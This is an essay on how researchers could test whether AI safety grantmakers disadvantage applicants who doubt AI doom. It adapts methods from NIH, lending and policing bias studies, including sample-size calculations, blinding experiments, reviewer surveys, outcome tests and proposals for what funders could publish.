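Public records leave out refused applicants, so a study of how funders treat doubters would need data that only the funders have. Researchers looking for bias in lending, policing and science have used four designs that could be adapted to AI safety grants. Much of the evidence on bias in science comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

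### Comparing approval rates

The simplest design compares the approval rates of doubters and other applicants. It needs every application a funder received over some period, the decision on each, a rating of the proposal's quality, and the applicant's view of AI risk. If doubters succeed less often than others whose proposals are equally good, their views, or something correlated with them, are probably hurting their chances.

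It is difficult to account for differences in researchers' quality. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports that Black researchers were 55% as likely as white researchers to win NIH funding in 2000–2006. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* found that differences in publication records explained a substantial part of the racial and ethnic gaps, but warns that explaining a gap doesn't solve the problem. A researcher may have published less because earlier reviewers treated them unfairly.

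Adjusting for the wrong thing can also hide bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods to exclude minorities. A study that compared only loan applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no bias. Adjusting for the "strategic judgment" score in Coefficient's governance call could cause the same problem. If reviewers gave doubters low scores because of their doubts, a study that compared only applicants with equal scores would miss the bias.

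The study would therefore need quality ratings from people who hadn't made the decisions. But outside raters have views on AI risk too, and a worried rater might sincerely think a doubter's project is worthless. A panel with both worried and doubtful raters would at least show how much the answer depended on who was judging.

Researchers who expect bias may also write worse proposals. Danielle Li, an economist whose NIH work is discussed below, told Love in *When the Experts Are Biased* that researchers who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their research and applications. A doubter who expects a refusal might spend two hours on a proposal instead of six. The funder could then judge every proposal fairly, and the study would correctly find no bias in its decisions, even though the doubter had lost the grant because of the funder's reputation.

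### How many doubters would it take?

Suppose a funder approves 10% of doubters and 20% of other applicants whose proposals are just as good. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the gap if it exists. They also usually test at the 5% level, which means accepting a one in twenty chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The standard formula for the number of applicants needed in each group is

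n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two approval rates would vary by chance, and the last is the size of the gap. So the study needs about 200 doubters and 200 others. With only 50 in each group, it would miss the gap about seven times out of ten.

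| Doubters approved | Others approved | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |
| 10% | 12% | About 3,800 |
| 2.5% | 5% | About 900 |
| 18.5% | 37% | About 90 |

Including more applicants who aren't doubters slightly reduces the number of doubters the study needs. With four non-doubters for every doubter, it could detect the gap in the first row with about 130 doubters. It would still need slightly more than 100 doubters, no matter how many non-doubters it included.

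Few AI safety funders are likely to get that many applications from doubters. Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, so for much of its giving there is no list of applicants to compare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and a study of that round would have needed more than twice that many doubters among the applicants. Even Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which invited people to challenge its views, had only 135 entries in total. By contrast, the NIH gets about 55,000 applications a year (Taffe, 2021, *Blinding peer review*), so a group that sent only 1% of them would provide 550.

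The LTFF is a more promising place to look. It approved about 37% of roughly 870 applications in the period covered by its 2023 report, and a halved approval rate is easier to detect when the usual rate is high. About 50 doubters, or 6% of the applicants, would have been enough to detect a halving. But the LTFF is closing, and its old applications might not show what the applicants thought about AI doom. MATS accepts around 5% of applicants, so a study there would need something like 900 people in each group, as in the fourth row.

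Funders could combine their records or use several years' worth. But a doubter who applied to three funders would appear three times in the combined records, and the funders' standards may have changed over the years. Combined records could also hide a disadvantage at one funder if another was generous to doubters.

### Changing one sentence

An experiment avoids the problem of rating quality. Researchers write two versions of a proposal that differ only in the applicant's stated view. For example, in a proposal for an interpretability tool, the applicant might put the probability of AI doom at 1% in one version and 30% in the other. Each reviewer sees one version, chosen at random. If the 1% version gets lower scores on average, the stated view must be the reason.

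Forscher (2019) used this method to look for racial and gender bias at the NIH. The study began with 48 real proposals, half of them funded, from 12 review panels. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* explains that the researchers changed the applicants' names to ones such as Greg Murphy or Latonya Jackson, and found little or no bias in the first round of reviews. It also criticises them for not checking systematically whether reviewers had guessed the study's purpose. Reviewers who guess it can take care to appear fair.

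Collecting enough reviews could be feasible because a score contains more information than a yes or no. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), medical researchers rated proposals from 1 to 10. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after adjusting for differences between proposals and between reviewers. If AI safety reviewers disagree about as much, an experiment would need roughly 180 reviews of each version to detect a difference of half a point. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 83 full-time AI safety staff at Coefficient and Longview, so four or five reviews each would be enough if they all took part.

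Getting grantmakers to take part without guessing the purpose would be hard. The field is small, so they might recognise a real proposal or ask colleagues about an applicant they had never heard of. A typical Coefficient investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, which an invented applicant can't provide, so the experiment could probably test only the first stage, such as the short expression of interest in the governance call. The funder's staff could agree in advance to occasional test applications without knowing when they would come.

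A more basic difficulty is that a view about AI doom is often part of the project. Researchers can change the name on a proposal without changing the science, but a proposal to show that alignment is easy makes little sense from someone who thinks it nearly impossible. This design works for tools and tests that are useful whatever the danger is, but it can't show whether funders are fair to research that depends on doubting AI doom.

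### Asking reviewers directly

A cheaper method is to ask reviewers whether they would discriminate. For *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) invited the 1,939 people on a professional society's mailing list to answer two surveys. The second had 292 respondents, only 6% of whom called themselves conservative overall. Respondents answered questions about discriminating against conservatives on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("somewhat") to 7 ("very much").

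| Decision | Answered 4 or more about themselves | Answered 4 or more about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Choosing between equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% | 44.1% |

More liberal respondents said they were more willing to discriminate. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and only about 15% of those invited answered it. The questions about papers and grants also asked only about work with a conservative perspective, so some respondents may have objected to any political slant. Inbar and Lammers' hiring question is less open to this objection, because it asked directly about preferring the more liberal of two candidates. *The Liberal and Conservative Experience Across Academic Disciplines*, a later study of 618 academics at four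 California State University campuses, added matching questions about liberals.

Researchers could easily ask grantmakers similar questions, but the answers would be harder to interpret. Inbar and Lammers accept that geologists needn't welcome a colleague who thinks the earth is flat, but point out that many political beliefs aren't true or false in that way. A claim about AI doom is a prediction, so a grantmaker can reasonably hold it against someone if the evidence clearly refutes it. But the evidence doesn't clearly settle how large the risk is. Researchers surveying grantmakers would therefore need to ask separately about penalising a bad argument and penalising a conclusion.

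The number of reviewers matters too. If AI safety grantmakers were as willing to discriminate as these psychologists said they themselves were, there would be about a 24% chance that an applicant's only investigator at Coefficient would be willing to discriminate. With three reviewers, as the NIH often uses at first, the chance that at least one would be willing rises to about 56%, but if only one were, the other two could outvote that reviewer.

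### Hiding the applicant's view

In the third design, reviewers judge real applications with and without the information that might bias them. If hiding applicants' views improves doubters' scores relative to other people's, doubters were probably at a disadvantage because of their views.

Nakamura and colleagues ran this kind of study on race at the NIH. They took 400 applications from Black researchers, 400 from white researchers with similar records and earlier scores, and 400 from white researchers chosen at random. Staff removed names, institutions and other clues from a copy of each application. Three new reviewers then read the original and three others read the edited copy.

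When reviewers saw the original applications, the matched white applicants scored better than the Black applicants by a fifth of a standard deviation. Hiding applicants' identities cut this gap by about half, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. But the main pre-specified test couldn't rule out chance, even with 1,200 applications and more than 7,000 reviews.

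Editing and checking took four to 12 hours per application, or at least 4,800 hours for the whole experiment. Even so, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of reviews of edited copies. That figure would probably be higher in AI safety, where there are far fewer researchers and many post their opinions online. A reviewer who recognised Nora Belrose's work on interpretability would probably remember that she thinks AI is easy to control.

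Hiding an applicant's opinions would also hide parts of their argument. An editor could remove a p(doom) from an applicant's biography, but couldn't remove the conclusion from a proposed paper on why AI takeover is unlikely. And Coefficient's investigators interview applicants, so the subject might come up anyway.

### Reviewers and the work they know best

Reviewers can still react to the work itself when names are hidden. Boudreau and colleagues ran a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

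Reviewers gave lower scores to work closer to their own field, with a gap of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant reviewers. The researchers attributed this to experts noticing more problems, which would make them tougher without being unfair.

The most novel fifth of proposals also scored much worse, though a little novelty raised scores. The researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's subject keywords that had never appeared together in published research. They adjusted for the applicants' publication records, the proposals' length and other factors, but couldn't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

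If AI safety grantmakers behave similarly, a proposal that rejects their usual assumptions could score badly because it is unfamiliar, even if they don't mind the author's opinions. A proposal that makes an unusual argument for AI doom could score badly for the same reason. But keywords are a poor measure of novelty in this debate, since an essay arguing that AI doom is unlikely could use the same keywords as one arguing that it is likely.

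Closeness had the opposite effect in a much larger study. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013, an early draft) used almost 100,000 NIH applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited them. Some committee members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. Li compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of these long-serving members. Each additional long-serving member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a modest improvement in the application's quality.

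Close reviewers were also better at recognising good work. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that this advantage slightly outweighed their bias. Excluding them would have lowered the quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). So a funder that replaced its AI safety specialists with neutral outsiders might remove some bias but choose worse projects.

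The two results don't necessarily conflict. Boudreau's reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals, while Li's met in committees and knew whose work they were discussing. AI safety grantmakers usually know who is applying, so their setting is more like Li's. But Li measured how close a reviewer was to an applicant's research, not whether the reviewer agreed with its conclusions. A reviewer who has spent years answering a doubter's arguments would cite the doubter often, but might be especially reluctant to fund them.

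### Do funded doubters do better work?

The fourth design, the outcome test, needs no information about refused applicants. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. Similarly, if funded doubters do better work than other grantees, the funder may be holding doubters to a higher standard.

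The test can also find bias where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying something illegal. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%, so the police seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

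The test compares averages, but to find the bar, a researcher has to compare the people who only just cleared it. If the bar is the same for everyone, the weakest doubter who got a grant should be about as promising as the weakest other grantee, even if the strongest doubters are much better than everyone else.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest combining the outcome test with approval rates. They prove that a group faced a higher bar if its approval rate is lower and its approved applicants do better afterwards, provided that the group's share of applicants with a given chance of doing well only rises, or only falls, as that chance increases. They found that this condition held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and police searches, and used the method on 2.8 million police stops in California.

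Doubters might well break that condition. Those who apply for AI safety grants could include a few established professors and many people who have read little about the subject, with hardly anyone in between. In this invented example, the funder accepts any project with at least a 50% chance of success:

| Applicants | Number | Chance of success | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doubters | 20 | 90% | 20 |
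| Weak doubters | 80 | 10% | 0 |
| Stronger others | 40 | 60% | 40 |
| Weaker others | 60 | 30% | 0 |

The funder requires a 50% chance of success from every applicant. It approves 20% of doubters and 40% of others, and 90% of the funded doubters succeed compared with 60% of the other grantees, so both tests wrongly suggest a higher bar for doubters. Because no doubter had a chance between 10% and 90%, the funder would have made the same choices if it had required an 85% chance from doubters, and the results can't show which rule it used.

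The test also needs a lot of grants. Telling a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 funded doubters and 80 other grantees. At a 10% approval rate, about 800 doubters would have to apply. Looking only at grantees who barely got funded would require many more applicants.

Success is also harder to define for research than for a loan, which is either repaid or not. People who worry about AI doom may think a paper that makes others worry less has done harm. Citation counts would favour whichever side had more researchers, and renewal by the same funder would repeat any bias in the first decision. Checking whether researchers' forecasts came true would be fairer, but most safety research doesn't produce forecasts.

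Li partly made up for the lack of data on refused applicants by matching the titles of NIH applications to later papers. This was possible because NIH applicants often do much of the research before they apply and publish it even if they don't get the grant. But a doubter who asks an AI safety funder for a year's salary usually hasn't done the work yet, and may never do it if refused.

### What a funder could publish

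A funder could release enough information to test for a disadvantage without naming anyone it had refused. It would need to include the following.

| Information | What it would show | How to protect applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by broad category | Whether doubters' projects fail for different reasons, such as scope, quality or lack of staff time | Combine several years and small categories |
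| Coded views on AI risk | How many doubters apply, and how many get grants | Use wide bands, such as p(doom) below 5%, 5–25% and above 25% |
| Reviewers' scores | Whether doubters with similar outside ratings score lower, or need higher scores to win | Publish averages, and let an outside researcher hold the individual scores |
| Renewal rates | Whether grantees who publish unwelcome results are less likely to get more money | Count everyone who asked for renewal, without names |

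A funder could collect applicants' views on AI risk by adding an optional question to its application form and sending the answers straight to an outside researcher, so that its own staff never saw them. Doubters might still decline to answer or overstate their worry. Counting the people who didn't answer as a separate group would at least show how many applicants' views were missing.

A funder would need to take more care when reporting on very small groups. If it reported that three doubters applied for governance grants in 2026 and that it refused all three, their friends could probably identify them. The funder could leave out any group with fewer than ten people, or wait until it had several years of data.

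Grant renewals may be the best place to start. The funder already knows who its grantees are and what they have published, and most of their names are public. It would only need to disclose who asked for more money and what it decided. That would have shown, for example, whether AI Impacts asked Open Philanthropy for another grant after 2023.

Other science funders have released figures like these. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* describes an award for young scientists whose organisers published, by gender, how many people applied, were invited to submit a full proposal, and won. The figures cover years before and after 2021, when the organisers began hiding applicants' identities at the first stage. Women's share of invitations was about the same as their share of first-stage applications. An AI safety funder could publish a similar table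 with bands of p(doom) in place of gender.

Neither the LTFF's acceptance rate nor Manifund's list of unfunded proposals is broken down by applicants' views. The LTFF's successor could include some anonymous refusals in its planned quarterly reports.
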